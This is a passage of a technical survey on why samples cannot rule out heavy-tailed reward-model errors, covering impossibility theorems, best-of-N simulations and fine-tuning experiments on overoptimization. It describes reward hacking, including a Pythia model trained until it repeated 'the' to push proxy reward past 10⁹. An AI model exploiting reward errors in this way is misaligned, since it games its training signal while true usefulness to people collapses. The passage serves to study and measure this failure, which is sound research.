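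Pr(test detects Q) ≤ a·(1 − ε)^n + 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ a + nε.

With 30,000 samples, a 5% significance level and ε = 10⁻⁶, the test detects the heavy tail at most 8% of the time. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the limit is 5.003%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Increasing the sample to 30 billion doesn't solve the problem, because the limit is again 8% when ε = 10⁻¹². The bound applies to every possible procedure, from a Hill plot to a neural network trained to recognize heavy tails. It also holds for every H, so the rare component can be arbitrarily extreme.

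Ruling out a heavy tail requires a test that declares a heavy-tailed distribution light with probability at most a, whatever that distribution is. Suppose the test declares a light-tailed distribution P light with probability b, based on n independent samples. Let Q be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − ε and from a heavy-tailed distribution with probability ε, so that Q is heavy-tailed. All n samples from Q come from P with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the test declares Q light with probability at least b·(1 − ε)^n, which cannot exceed a. Since this holds for every ε > 0, however small, b cannot exceed a either. At a = 5%, the test would declare even a normal distribution light at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and declaring tails light at random 5% of the time.

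### Cutting off a heavy tail

No sample can prove that a tail is heavy either. Take a heavy-tailed distribution H and discard all values above a cutoff T. The resulting distribution, H_T, has an upper limit, so it is light-tailed. Let δ = H̄(T), the probability that a sample from H exceeds T. All n samples from H fall below T with probability (1 − δ)^n, and when they do, they have the same distribution as n samples from H_T. If a test's false alarm rate is at most a for every light-tailed distribution, it therefore detects H with probability at most a + nδ. We can make δ as small as we like by raising T, so the detection probability is at most a.

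For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, a cutoff at 1,000 removes one value in a billion. A sample of 30,000 has a 0.003% chance of including such a value.

This second result matters less in practice. Every real reward model has a highest score, so its distribution is already cut off somewhere. The Pareto distribution with a cutoff at 1,000 is still dangerous, because the cutoff hardly changes the KL divergence needed to reach rewards of 100. A very slow decline over a wide range of sampled rewards is therefore useful evidence of danger, even though it proves nothing about the limit. But if the sample shows a fast decline, that does not give assurance that the tail is safe beyond the sampled range.

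Even an ever-growing sample does not always lead to the right answer eventually. In *Almost sure classification of densities*, Devroye and Lugosi (2002) call a class of densities discernible if some rule, applied repeatedly as the sample grows, makes only finitely many mistakes about whether the true density belongs to the class, whatever that density is. The class of densities with a single peak is discernible, but the class of densities with bounded support is not.

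Any rule for classifying tails as heavy or light from a growing sample fails for a similar reason. We start with a light-tailed distribution and draw samples until the rule classifies it as light. Then we mix in a heavy-tailed component so rare that it would almost certainly not have appeared yet. The distribution is now heavy-tailed, so the rule must eventually change its answer. Once it has, we cut off the tail far beyond anything sampled so far, and the rule must change its answer again. If we repeat this forever with smaller and smaller changes, the distributions converge to one on which the rule will probably never settle.

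### The classical impossibility results

The contamination argument is related to a much older theorem. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that without further restrictions on the distribution, no useful test of its mean exists, because any test of whether the mean equals a given value has power no greater than its level.

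Davidson (2010), in *Statistical Inference in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, constructs a variable that equals 1/p² − 1/p with a small probability p and is otherwise a standard normal draw minus 1/p. Its mean is zero for every p. With p = 0.001, a sample of 100 does not contain the rare value about 90% of the time. The sample then looks like it came from a normal distribution with mean −1,000 and standard deviation 1, so the usual t-statistic is around −10,000 and the test rejects the true mean of zero.

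All moments of this distribution are finite, so assuming that moments exist does not help. Davidson shows that a numerical bound does help, such as E|Z|^(1+d) < B for known B and d > 0. Similarly, Devroye and Lugosi find that nobody can reliably tell whether a density has bounded support, but that it is easy to check whether the support lies between −c and c for a known c, by looking for observations outside that interval.

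Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) shows that data can still bound many features of a distribution, but only in one direction. For example, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three. The lower bound is the smallest number of peaks among all distributions close enough to the data.

This does not help decide whether a tail is heavy, because both heavy-tailed and light-tailed distributions lie arbitrarily close to any data. It does apply to the average of e^(sU), which limits the reward available at a given KL divergence when the tail is light. Very rare high rewards can make that average arbitrarily large without changing the sample, so the data can give a lower bound on it but never an upper bound. Sampling can therefore show that a KL penalty is too weak to contain the reward, but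 not that it is strong enough.

### What the unseen outputs could cost

Suppose a set of answers has a total probability of one in a million under the base policy. A sample of 30,000 contains none of them with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^30,000, or 97%. A policy that produces these answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats from the base policy, by the KL formula for rare events. If these answers have a reward of 1,000 and other rewards average about zero, the average reward rises by about 10. For a standard normal reward, no policy could gain more than about 0.4 at the same KL divergence.

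The rare answers add only 0.001 to the base policy's average reward, too little to notice. This distribution is also formally light-tailed, because no reward exceeds 1,000. The harm comes from a high score that is much too common for its size, regardless of the tail's formal class.

The table shows how quickly sampling falls behind as the set becomes rarer.

| Base probability of the set | Chance that 30,000 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of one hit | KL divergence to raise it to 1% |
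|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 30,000 | 0.036 nats |
| 10⁻⁶ | 97% | 3 million | 0.082 nats |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.997% | 3 billion | 0.15 nats |
| 10⁻¹² | over 99.9999% | 3 trillion | 0.22 nats |
| 10⁻⁴⁶ | practically certain | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.0 nats |

Making the set ten times rarer multiplies the number of samples needed by ten but adds only 0.023 nats. Ruling out every set that a policy could reach with one nat would take more samples than anyone could draw.

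The reward of 1,000 is an assumption. If the rare answers scored 10, the average would rise by only 0.1, less than the policy could gain by making ordinary good answers more common. At the same KL divergence, the policy gains more from the one-in-a-million set than it would from a standard normal reward only if the set's reward exceeds about 40 standard deviations, and there may be no text that scores that high.

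### The same limit for best-of-N

Best-of-N is much less exposed to unseen answers than training is, because it cannot multiply the probability of any answer by more than N. With N = 64, the one-in-a-million set appears in at most 0.0064% of the selected answers and adds at most 0.064 to the average reward. Yet best-of-64 has a KL divergence of up to 3.2 nats, about 40 times the 0.08 nats in the example above. KL divergence alone therefore does not reliably show how exposed an optimizer is to rare errors.

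Gui and colleagues made this precise in October 2026. Let g(u) be the average true utility of answers whose reward lies at quantile u among answers to the same prompt, and let A(N) be the average utility of the answer that best-of-N selects. The selected answer is the highest of N draws, so its quantile has density N·u^(N−1), and A(N) is the average of g with that weight. Their lemma on "invisible tails" compares two reward models whose curves g are identical except in the top fraction δ of answers. If utility lies between v_min and v_max, then

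|A(N) − A′(N)| ≤ (v_max − v_min)·(1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ (v_max − v_min)·Nδ.

The proof is the same as for the contamination bound. The two averages can differ only if one of the N draws lands in the top fraction δ, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the difference is at most 0.0064% of the range of utility at N = 64, but it can reach 63% at N = 1,000,000. A defect in the top fraction δ therefore starts to matter when N is around 1/δ.

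Their contamination result, Proposition A.9, applies the mixture argument to the error X. It assumes that utility is bounded and independent of the error. The error usually comes from a distribution with exponential or lighter tails, but with probability ε it comes from one with a power-law tail. However small ε is, the average utility of the highest-scoring answers tends to the base average, because nearly all extremely high rewards come from the heavy component and carry no information about utility. So if best-of-N beats random choice at any N, average utility peaks at some finite N and falls back toward the base average as N grows further. The proof also shows that, for any kind of rare error, contamination changes average utility at any given N by at most Nε times the range of utility.

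Corollary A.10 applies this to measured curves. Suppose someone has measured A(N) for all N up to M, the number of answers in the pool. For any tolerance γ, there is another curve g′ that matches g except in a tiny top fraction. Its average utility stays within γ of the measured values up to M, then returns to the base average of g′ as N grows. The paper proves this through the contamination model, but it also follows directly from the lemma if δ is at most γ/(M·(v_max − v_min)). With right-or-wrong answers, a pool of 256 and a tolerance of one percentage point, δ is about 0.004%. A defect in one answer out of 25,600 could therefore go almost undetected up to N = 256 but remove nearly all the benefit of selection by N = 100,000.

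Gui and colleagues conclude that nobody should extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the pool, which follows from the corollary. They also suggest finding the limiting slope of the log-survival plot for low-utility answers and using it to predict what happens at large N. This has the same problem, because the slope is also a limit. By their Proposition A.9, an arbitrarily rare heavy-tailed component makes the slope zero, and no pool is large enough to rule out every such component.

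### Heavy tails with a tail index of zero

Even knowing ξ exactly would not always settle whether the tail is heavy. In the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, a tail is heavy if it decays more slowly than any exponential. Bryson proposed a similar definition in 1974 for hydrological and other non-negative data. The tail index ξ, however, is positive only for tails that resemble a power law. Many distributions with tails between power laws and exponentials are heavy but have ξ = 0.

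The average excess over a threshold t shows the difference. It is constant for an exponential distribution, t/2 for a Pareto distribution with α = 3, and 2√t + 2 for the "stretched exponential" tail exp(−√x). The last of these grows without limit but becomes negligible compared with t. For reasonably regular tails, a tail is heavy when its average excess grows without limit, while ξ > 0 means that the average excess grows in proportion to t. The stretched exponential meets only the first condition, as does the lognormal, whose average excess grows roughly like t/log t.

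These distributions are no safer than power laws at the scales that matter. In the earlier table, the standard lognormal and the Pareto with α = 3 require almost the same KL divergence at a reward of 100. Similarly, in Davidson's simulations with samples of 100, lognormal data with a large enough spread distorted inference about the Gini index of inequality about as badly as Pareto data did.

Even if we knew that ξ was exactly 0, the tail could be exponential or lighter, in which case Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues applies, or something like lognormal, in which case their Theorem 1 applies.

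### The sub-Weibull parameter

A second parameter can separate most of these cases. Zhang and colleagues work with sub-Weibull variables, which satisfy

Pr(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some scale K and all t ≥ 0. With θ = 2 the tail is no heavier than a normal one, with θ = 1 it is no heavier than an exponential one, and values below 1 allow heavier tails. Because this is only an upper bound, a variable that satisfies it for one θ also satisfies it for every smaller θ, with a different K. The informative number is the largest θ that works, and "θ" refers to that value from here on.

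The normal distribution has θ = 2, the exponential has θ = 1, and exp(−√x) has θ = 1/2. All three have ξ = 0, so θ distinguishes tails that ξ does not. The tail is heavy if θ is below 1 and light if θ is above 1. If θ is exactly 1, it can be either. For instance, the tail exp(−x/log x) has θ = 1 but is slightly heavier than every exponential. Lognormal and power-law tails have θ = 0 because no positive θ describes them.

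To estimate θ, suppose the tail is exactly exp(−(x/K)^θ). Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log F̄(x)) = θ·log x − θ·log K,

which is a straight line in log x with slope θ. With two tail probabilities q₁ and q₂ and the corresponding quantiles x₁ and x₂, the estimate is

θ̂ = log(log(1/q₂) / log(1/q₁)) / log(x₂/x₁).

Another method uses maxima. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of n sub-Weibull variables with θ below 1 grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and that independent Weibull variables reach this rate. A researcher could split the rewards into blocks of size n, for several values of n, and average the highest reward per block. Plotting the logarithm of that average against log log n would give a slope that estimates 1/θ. However, log n only triples between blocks of 10 and blocks of 1,000, so the points cover a short range of log log n.

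The next table applies the two-quantile formula to exact distributions, with no sampling error, using the top 1% and top 0.1% points.

| Distribution | True θ | Estimate from the top 1% and 0.1% points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2 | 1.43 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Exponential plus 5 | 1 | 1.89 |
| Pareto, α = 5 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Stretched exponential, exp(−√x) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Standard lognormal | 0 | 0.53 |
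| Pareto, α = 3 | 0 | 0.53 |

Like the Hill estimate, this estimate depends on the location of zero, and adding 5 to exponential data nearly doubles the estimate. A Pareto distribution with α = 5 gives 0.88, which is less than two standard errors from the exponential value of 1 with 30,000 samples. The last three distributions, a stretched exponential, a lognormal and a power law, give nearly the same result, each with a standard error between 0.03 and 0.04 at the same sample size.

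### Why lognormal and power-law samples look alike

The lognormal has ξ = 0 only in the limit, which it approaches very slowly. At any point in a smooth tail, one can compute the ξ of the generalized Pareto distribution that best matches the tail there. For a standard lognormal, this local ξ is 0.25 at the top 1% point, the same as for a power law with α = 4. It is 0.21 at the top 0.1% point, 0.16 at one in a million and still 0.14 at one in a billion.

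With 300 exceedances, a generalized Pareto fit near these values has a standard error of about 0.07. A test on lognormal data would usually reject ξ = 0, even though ξ = 0 is correct. To recognize the lognormal, an analyst would have to see the estimate fall as the threshold rises. The fall from 0.25 to 0.21 would reach two standard errors only with around five million samples. A lognormal reward and a power-law reward can therefore look the same in any sample of ordinary size and still differ greatly at probabilities of 10⁻²⁰.

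This is partly a limit on all estimators. Novak (2014), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*, describes a theorem by Hall and Welsh about classes of distributions whose tails are close to a power law. No estimator of the tail exponent can have an error that shrinks faster than n^(−r) across the whole class, where n is the sample size and r gets smaller as the class allows larger departures from an exact power law. With r = 0.1, making the error ten times smaller would take ten billion times as much data. Novak proves a version of the theorem that holds at finite sample sizes. These bounds apply even when the researcher knows that the tail is approximately a power law.

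### What a sample can establish

Researchers can test claims about a stated range of probabilities without assuming anything about the tail's shape. With 30,000 independent rewards, they can be 95% confident that at most one answer in 10,000 scores higher than the highest reward in the sample. About 30 of those rewards fall in the top 0.1%, which is enough to estimate that cutoff fairly well, so they can check whether the reward distribution falls faster than an exponential between the top 10% and the top 0.1%. For best-of-N with N far below the sample size, this covers nearly all the answers that selection would favor.

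A policy trained with a KL penalty may still reach rewards outside the sampled range unless something else limits them. Clipping the scores to an interval of width B limits the rise in average reward to B·√(KL/2), whatever the tail looks like. For B = 20 and a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, the limit is about 4. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but that clipping can introduce errors of its own. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing. Bad text that the reward model scored at or above the upper limit would also still get the highest possible score.

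The alternative is to assume something explicit about the tail. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* notes, citing Donoho, that useful confidence bands usually do not exist for arbitrary curves, so a statistician has to assume some smoothness or a particular shape. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2023) show how much one has to assume to test tails in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*. The hazard rate is the density at x divided by the tail function at x. They call a distribution light-tailed if its hazard rate never falls, and heavy-tailed if the rate falls fast enough over a large enough part of the distribution.

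Even if the density is assumed to be continuous and always decreasing, a finite sample cannot rule out a falling hazard rate. The proof divides an exponential distribution into many pieces of equal probability and alters some of them at random. Each altered piece gets one of two shapes, whose average is the original shape. A single observation from a piece therefore carries no information about whether the piece is altered, and if there are enough pieces, almost none contains two observations. Tests of the hazard rate can thus fail to detect that it falls, even in the part of the distribution that the sample covers well. However, the altered pieces keep their original probabilities, so the overall decline remains nearly exponential, and the construction does not by itself produce the dangerous tails of Theorem 1.

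They prove that a test works with a finite number of samples under stronger assumptions, including limits on how abruptly the quantiles can change and a heavy region that forms one continuous stretch. Their main experiments used about 51 million and 300 million samples to distinguish a half-normal distribution from a Lomax distribution, which is a shifted Pareto. The test began to separate the two with fewer samples, but without a guarantee. It divides the data into 32 groups of equal probability and leaves out the top group, so it does not examine roughly the top 3% of the data. Its conclusion about more extreme values assumes that the same pattern continues.

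In *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020), the economists Sasaki and Wang instead assume that an extreme value law describes the largest observations, and use this to test whether a given moment is finite. They take the k largest values, subtract the smallest of these from each, and divide by the difference between the largest and smallest of the k. This removes the location and scale, so the limiting distribution depends only on the tail index, and a likelihood-ratio test can compare indices below 1 with indices above 1. They applied the test to supermarket sales data and found that replacing zero sales with tiny positive numbers before taking logarithms, a common practice, produced tails too heavy for standard methods.

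For rewards, one could apply such a test to e^(sU) for a chosen s, since the light-tail guarantee requires e^(sU) to have a finite mean for some s > 0. The reward's zero point would not matter, because adding a constant to U only rescales e^(sU). But if U is lognormal, the tail of e^(sU) is too heavy for any extreme value law to apply, so the test's assumption would fail in a case the test is meant to detect.

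### Whether the assumptions suit reward models

The same problem applies to floods and stock prices, but hydrologists and financial analysts still extrapolate tails because they have reasons to expect some continuity between moderate and extreme events. Much the same weather produces moderate and large floods, so moderate floods are informative about large ones. This fails in places where ordinary rain causes most floods and hurricanes cause a few, but hydrologists can model the two causes separately because they know about both.

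The contaminated mixture is a fairly realistic possibility for a reward model. The scores of ordinary answers vary with length, tone, correctness and other features that the training data covered. An odd string of tokens may get a high score for a different reason, because the training comparisons did not constrain the network's scores for such strings. The shape of the ordinary distribution then carries little information about how often such strings occur or how high they score. Even if the network's output changes smoothly with its internal numerical inputs, replacing one token can change those inputs by a large amount.

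How far the estimate extrapolates matters even more. A hydrologist with a hundred years of records might estimate the thousand-year flood, which is ten times rarer than anything in the data. An error at probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰ would not change how high a dam needs to be. But a policy within one nat of the base policy can reach text with a base probability of 10⁻⁴⁶, and training favors whatever scores highest. No smoothness assumption has been checked over anything like that range in any field.

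However, reinforcement learning finds high-scoring text by sampling from the current policy. If a training run draws ten million answers, a set of answers with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶ will not appear among them unless training first makes it much more common. A sample from the base policy as large as the training run would therefore cover most of what the run could encounter in its early stages. As training changes the policy, text that was once too rare to sample can become likely through a series of small steps, each of which raises the reward a little. Samples from the base policy give little information about that later stage, so a researcher would need to keep sampling from the policy as it changes.

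## Experiments in which the true error tail is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the error distribution, so its tail class is known from the start. The researcher can then measure how many answers it takes before a given tail has a visible effect. The results do not show which tail the errors of real reward models have.

Most of these experiments use the model from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, in which reward is utility plus an independent error. The paper assumes independence because earlier work had already covered proxies that conflict with the goal, and finds it more interesting that outcomes can be bad even when error and utility are unrelated.

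### Best-of-N up to 65,536

Kwa and colleagues proved two more theorems about this model, both about the average utility of answers whose reward exceeds a threshold t. In Theorem 5, average utility returns to its base value as t grows if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of utility. This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat over short distances. An answer with utility v needs an error above t − v, and for ordinary values of v this is almost as likely as an error above t, so passing the threshold is only weak evidence about v. In Theorem 6, average utility grows without bound if utility has no upper limit and the tail of the error falls so fast that F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal distribution.

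To test this, they drew utility V and error X independently, added them to get the reward U, and kept the draw with the highest U out of N. N ranged from 1 to 65,536, and they repeated each selection 100 times. Utility had a standard deviation of 2 and was either normal or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom. The error had a standard deviation of 1 and was normal, lognormal, or Student-t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. They also tried a Lévy error, which has a power-law tail with α = 1/2 and infinite variance. Except in the Lévy case, the correlation between reward and utility was 0.89, so these are fairly good reward models.

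Average utility rose over the whole range with normal error and never rose significantly above zero with Lévy error. In five of the other six cases, it rose at first and began to decline at an N of around 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, where error followed a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and utility followed one with 10, average utility peaked only at about N = 100,000. That is above the largest N the paper states, so either the plotted range was wider than stated or the peak lies at its edge.

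The peak comes late because utility has twice the spread of the error, so moderately high rewards come mostly from utility even though the error has the heavier tail. Rewards come mostly from error only beyond the point where the two tail functions cross. The table gives this point, calculated for each of the four Student-t cases.

| Utility V | Error X | Tails cross at | Probability of an error beyond it | Expected number in 30,000 draws | Utility turned down near |
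|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | t, 3 degrees | 6.3 | 1 in 1,200 | 25 | N = 10² to 10³ |
| t, 10 degrees | t, 3 degrees | 8.8 | 1 in 3,300 | 9 | N = 10² to 10³ |
| Normal | t, 5 degrees | 7.4 | 1 in 9,400 | 3 | N = 10² to 10³ |
| t, 10 degrees | t, 5 degrees | 15.5 | 1 in 350,000 | 0.09 | N = 10⁵ |

In the last row, a sample of 30,000 would contain an error beyond the crossing only about 8% of the time, so even a researcher who could compute every error exactly would usually see none from the region that matters. The planted tail is a power law with α = 5, which a fit to the top 1% would probably detect. But such a fit would not show where the tail starts to matter, because that also depends on utility.

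In one of the lognormal cases, utility is Student-t and so has the heavier tail, because a lognormal tail eventually falls below every power law. Theorem 5 therefore does not apply, and extremely high rewards should eventually come from good answers. But for a standard lognormal rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, utility would recover only at an N above 10⁴⁰. At any N that could be tested, utility rises and then falls, as it does when the theorem applies.

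The measured curves are also rough because they average only 100 repetitions. Once the selection is determined by error, the winner's utility has a standard deviation of about 2, so the average over 100 trials has a standard error of about 0.2. That is small enough to see utility fall back toward zero but too large to locate the peak precisely, and the paper gives the peaks only as orders of magnitude.

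### Student-t errors up to N = 512

Gui and colleagues ran larger and more precise simulations with smaller N. They combined three distributions of utility, six correlations between reward and utility (from 0.5 to 0.95) and nine kinds of error, for 162 cells in total. In each cell they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and computed average utility for 18 values of N up to 512. They counted a downturn only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to N = 512 was above zero, after allowing for the choice of peak.

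Their main results use utility that is uniform between −√3 and √3, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Neither normal nor Laplace error ever produced a downturn, though with Laplace error utility mostly levelled off. Student-t error with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a downturn at all six correlations. With 10 degrees of freedom the results were transitional, with no statistically supported downturn. With 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at N = 512 in every cell, as if the error were normal. All six Student-t errors belong to the same class, and their theorem predicts that average utility returns to the base average for each.

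The difference lies in the speed of the return. A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a power-law tail with α = ν. At a very high reward s, the average utility exceeds the base average by about (ν + 1)·Var(V)/s. The winner among N answers has a reward near s_N, the level that an error exceeds with probability 1/N, and s_N grows like N^(1/ν). The advantage of best-of-N over random choice therefore shrinks like

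N^(−1/ν).

At N = 512 this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5, so little of the advantage should be left. For ν = 30 it is 0.81, and N would have to be 512¹², or about 3 × 10³², to bring it down to 0.08.

This rate describes the end of the decline. The start depends on where the error stops behaving like a normal one. The log density of a standard Student-t variable falls at the rate (ν + 1)x/(ν + x²), which increases up to x = √ν and then decreases, whereas for a normal distribution the rate increases at every x. Past this point, a larger error explains a still higher reward better than higher utility does, so average utility falls as the reward rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a similar effect. With normal error, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly as the measure is maximized, but with power-law error it can become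 negative.

Gui and colleagues use this to derive a rule of thumb that the best N is one over the probability that a Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom exceeds √ν. The rule gives about 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5, while exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers gives 5, 11 and 22 to 24. The next table lists the rule's values for their six Student-t errors, along with the local ξ at the top 1% of the error.

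| ν | True ξ | Local ξ at the top 1% | N^(−1/ν) at N = 512 | Best N by the rule | Result up to N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 9 | downturn in all six cells |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 11 | downturn in all six cells |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 17 | downturn in all six cells |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 40 | downturn in all six cells |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 200 | transitional |
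| 30 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.81 | 330,000 | still rising in all six cells |

A tail test would also miss the heavy tails that best-of-512 failed to reveal. At the top 1%, the error with ν = 10 looks exponential, and the one with ν = 30 looks normal (a normal distribution has a fitted ξ of about −0.09 there). More data at the same threshold would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. For ν = 30, the local ξ turns positive only near the top 1 in 330,000, which is also where best-of-N would begin to fail. A sample of 30,000 errors would probably contain none from that region.

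A more accurate reward model delays the downturn and makes it smaller, but does not remove it. For ν = 2.5, utility peaked at N = 12 with a correlation of 0.5 and at N = 32 with a correlation of 0.95, and the drop from the peak to N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of utility. For ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, utility peaked at N = 128 and then dropped by 0.018, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.024. With 100 repetitions instead of 20,000, that interval would have been about 14 times as wide, and the drop would have been undetectable.

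The number of downturns also depended on the distribution of utility. Right-or-wrong answers gave 28 downturns in 54 cells, compared with 24 for uniform utility and 17 for normal utility. Normal utility has no upper limit, so the highest rewards can come from high utility as well as from large errors, as they do in the experiment of Kwa and colleagues.

### Failures without a heavy tail

Planted errors can also test whether a light tail is enough for safety. In 12 further cells, Gui and colleagues used normal error whose standard deviation depends on utility, V. In six of them, the standard deviation is proportional to e^(−V/√3), so it is about seven times as large for the worst answers as for the best. Four of these six had downturns, with peaks at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

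The largest drop was 1.94. Since utility cannot exceed √3, or about 1.73, average utility must have ended below zero, which is worse than random choice. In the cell with a correlation of 0.8, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.83, yet utility fell by 0.60 after N = 32. When the error was instead largest for the best answers, utility was highest at N = 512 in all six cells.

These failures come sooner than most of those with heavy-tailed error, and no estimate of ξ would predict them. They depend on which answers have the largest errors. Making the error grow with the size of V, in either direction, did not cause a downturn. In those cells the best and worst answers have equally large errors, and the best answers get the highest rewards because their utility adds to the reward.

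Researchers can also plant a defect without specifying an error distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a score that equals true reward except in a top slice of answers, where it falls as true reward rises. The researchers measure how often best-of-N picks an answer at least 10% better than a random one, over 300 resamplings of the data. This design sets the location of the defect directly. By the invisible-tails lemma, the defect starts to matter when N is about one over the width of the slice, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

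### A planted error in reinforcement learning

Best-of-N can only pick among answers that the base policy writes. To see what training does, Kwa and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depends on how often the word "the" appears in the answer. The reward model was also derived from Pythia 1B. The training software automatically adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5, and the researchers did not clip the rewards.

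Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its answers repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, so the error must have grown steeply with the number of times "the" appeared. If the growth was exponential, each extra "the" multiplied the error by at least about 1.08. If the error grew as a power of the count, the exponent was nearly 4 or higher.

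In this run, training reached rare text through small steps. A 256-token passage of ordinary English contains perhaps a dozen uses of "the", so a tail estimate from base-policy samples would have missed the rewards that eventually dominated, unless the researcher already knew how the error depended on that count.

The evidence for catastrophic Goodhart itself is weaker, because the paper illustrates the change with two sample answers and does not plot true utility against KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the basic pattern can occur, and note that other settings, such as clipped rewards, would prevent it.

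### Stretching the scores of a real reward model

Zhang and colleagues made a more systematic test in 2026. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on dialogue and then trained it against a small reward model, whose score they call the proxy reward. A stronger reward model, which took no part in training, supplied a "gold reward" as a stand-in for true utility. They say explicitly that they do not claim the original proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Instead, they rescaled it to a standard location and spread and replaced each score r with

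sign(r)·|r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

This transformation keeps the order of the answers and changes only the distances between their scores, so any difference in training comes from the scale of the scores. With κ = 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, a score of 1 stays 1, and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores have a tail like a normal distribution's, the new scores have the sub-Weibull parameter θ = 2/κ, which is 0.25 for κ = 8.

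For κ = 8, the original scores looked light-tailed in the histograms, but the transformed scores deviated markedly from normal in the tails of the quantile plot. The plot alone would be weak evidence about the tail, but here the tail is known by construction.

As a second check, they computed the sample average of e^(sU). At s = −0.4, the average was 1.8 for the original scores and 5.8 million for the transformed ones. However, a negative s gives the most weight to the lowest rewards, whereas the failure theorem concerns the highest. The slope of the logarithm of this average, which is a weighted average of the transformed scores, was −47.5. Undoing the eighth power gives an original score of about −1.6. The extreme values in this check therefore came from fairly ordinary scores that the transformation had magnified, not from very rare text.

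The training runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt (four in these runs). Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps and was evaluated on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps. Under a KL penalty and with κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed. The batch size implies that a full run on one device scored at most about 48,000 answers, so the collapse appeared within a sample no larger than those researchers use to fit tails. It may have appeared so soon because common scores were magnified.

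They then replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

log Σ P(y)²/Q(y),

and it penalizes large increases in the probability of rare text much more heavily. Making a one-in-a-million event happen 1% of the time costs 0.08 nats of KL divergence but 4.6 nats of this divergence. With these penalties, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, and all runs used the same penalty weight, β = 1.

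In a second construction, Zhang and colleagues kept the original scores and added Weibull noise with its mean subtracted, using shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5. Before the subtraction, noise with a shape of 0.2 has a median of about 0.16 times the scale parameter and a mean of 120 times, and one draw in a thousand exceeds 15,000 times. The gold reward again rose and levelled off at every noise level. However, the plotted runs all use Rényi penalties of order 2 or higher, so they do not show whether a KL penalty would have failed.

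This noise should also do less harm than the errors of a fixed reward model. It has mean zero for every answer, so it doesn't change the average reward of any text or which policy is best. It can make training unstable, but no text reliably earns a high reward through error. A fixed reward model makes the same error each time it scores a text, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors, as Pythia did with "the".

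## Rewards sampled from open reward models

Finding out whether a real reward model's rewards are heavy-tailed or light-tailed requires scoring a large sample of text and examining the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues published the first such measurement in 2024, in the same paper as their theorems. They concluded that the rewards were probably light-tailed and took this as a sign that the errors are too.

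### The samples and the plots

Both of the chosen reward models had done reasonably well on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The smaller is an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. The larger is Starling 7B-alpha, which researchers at Berkeley trained from Llama 2 7B-chat.

The reward models scored two sets of text. The first was 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with every token picked uniformly at random. The second was 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat generated at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Each sequence in the second set began with five random tokens instead of a user's question.

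The paper is inconsistent about which models scored the random sequences. The main text lists Pythia 1.4B and Llama 7B-chat, but the figure captions list Pythia and Starling. The captions are almost certainly right, because Llama 7B-chat generates text rather than scores, and the results section also discusses Starling's scores on random inputs. The table follows the captions.

| Sample | Histogram | Normal quantile plot | Exponential quantile plot | Hill plot |
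|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, random tokens | shown without comment | roughly straight | none | none |
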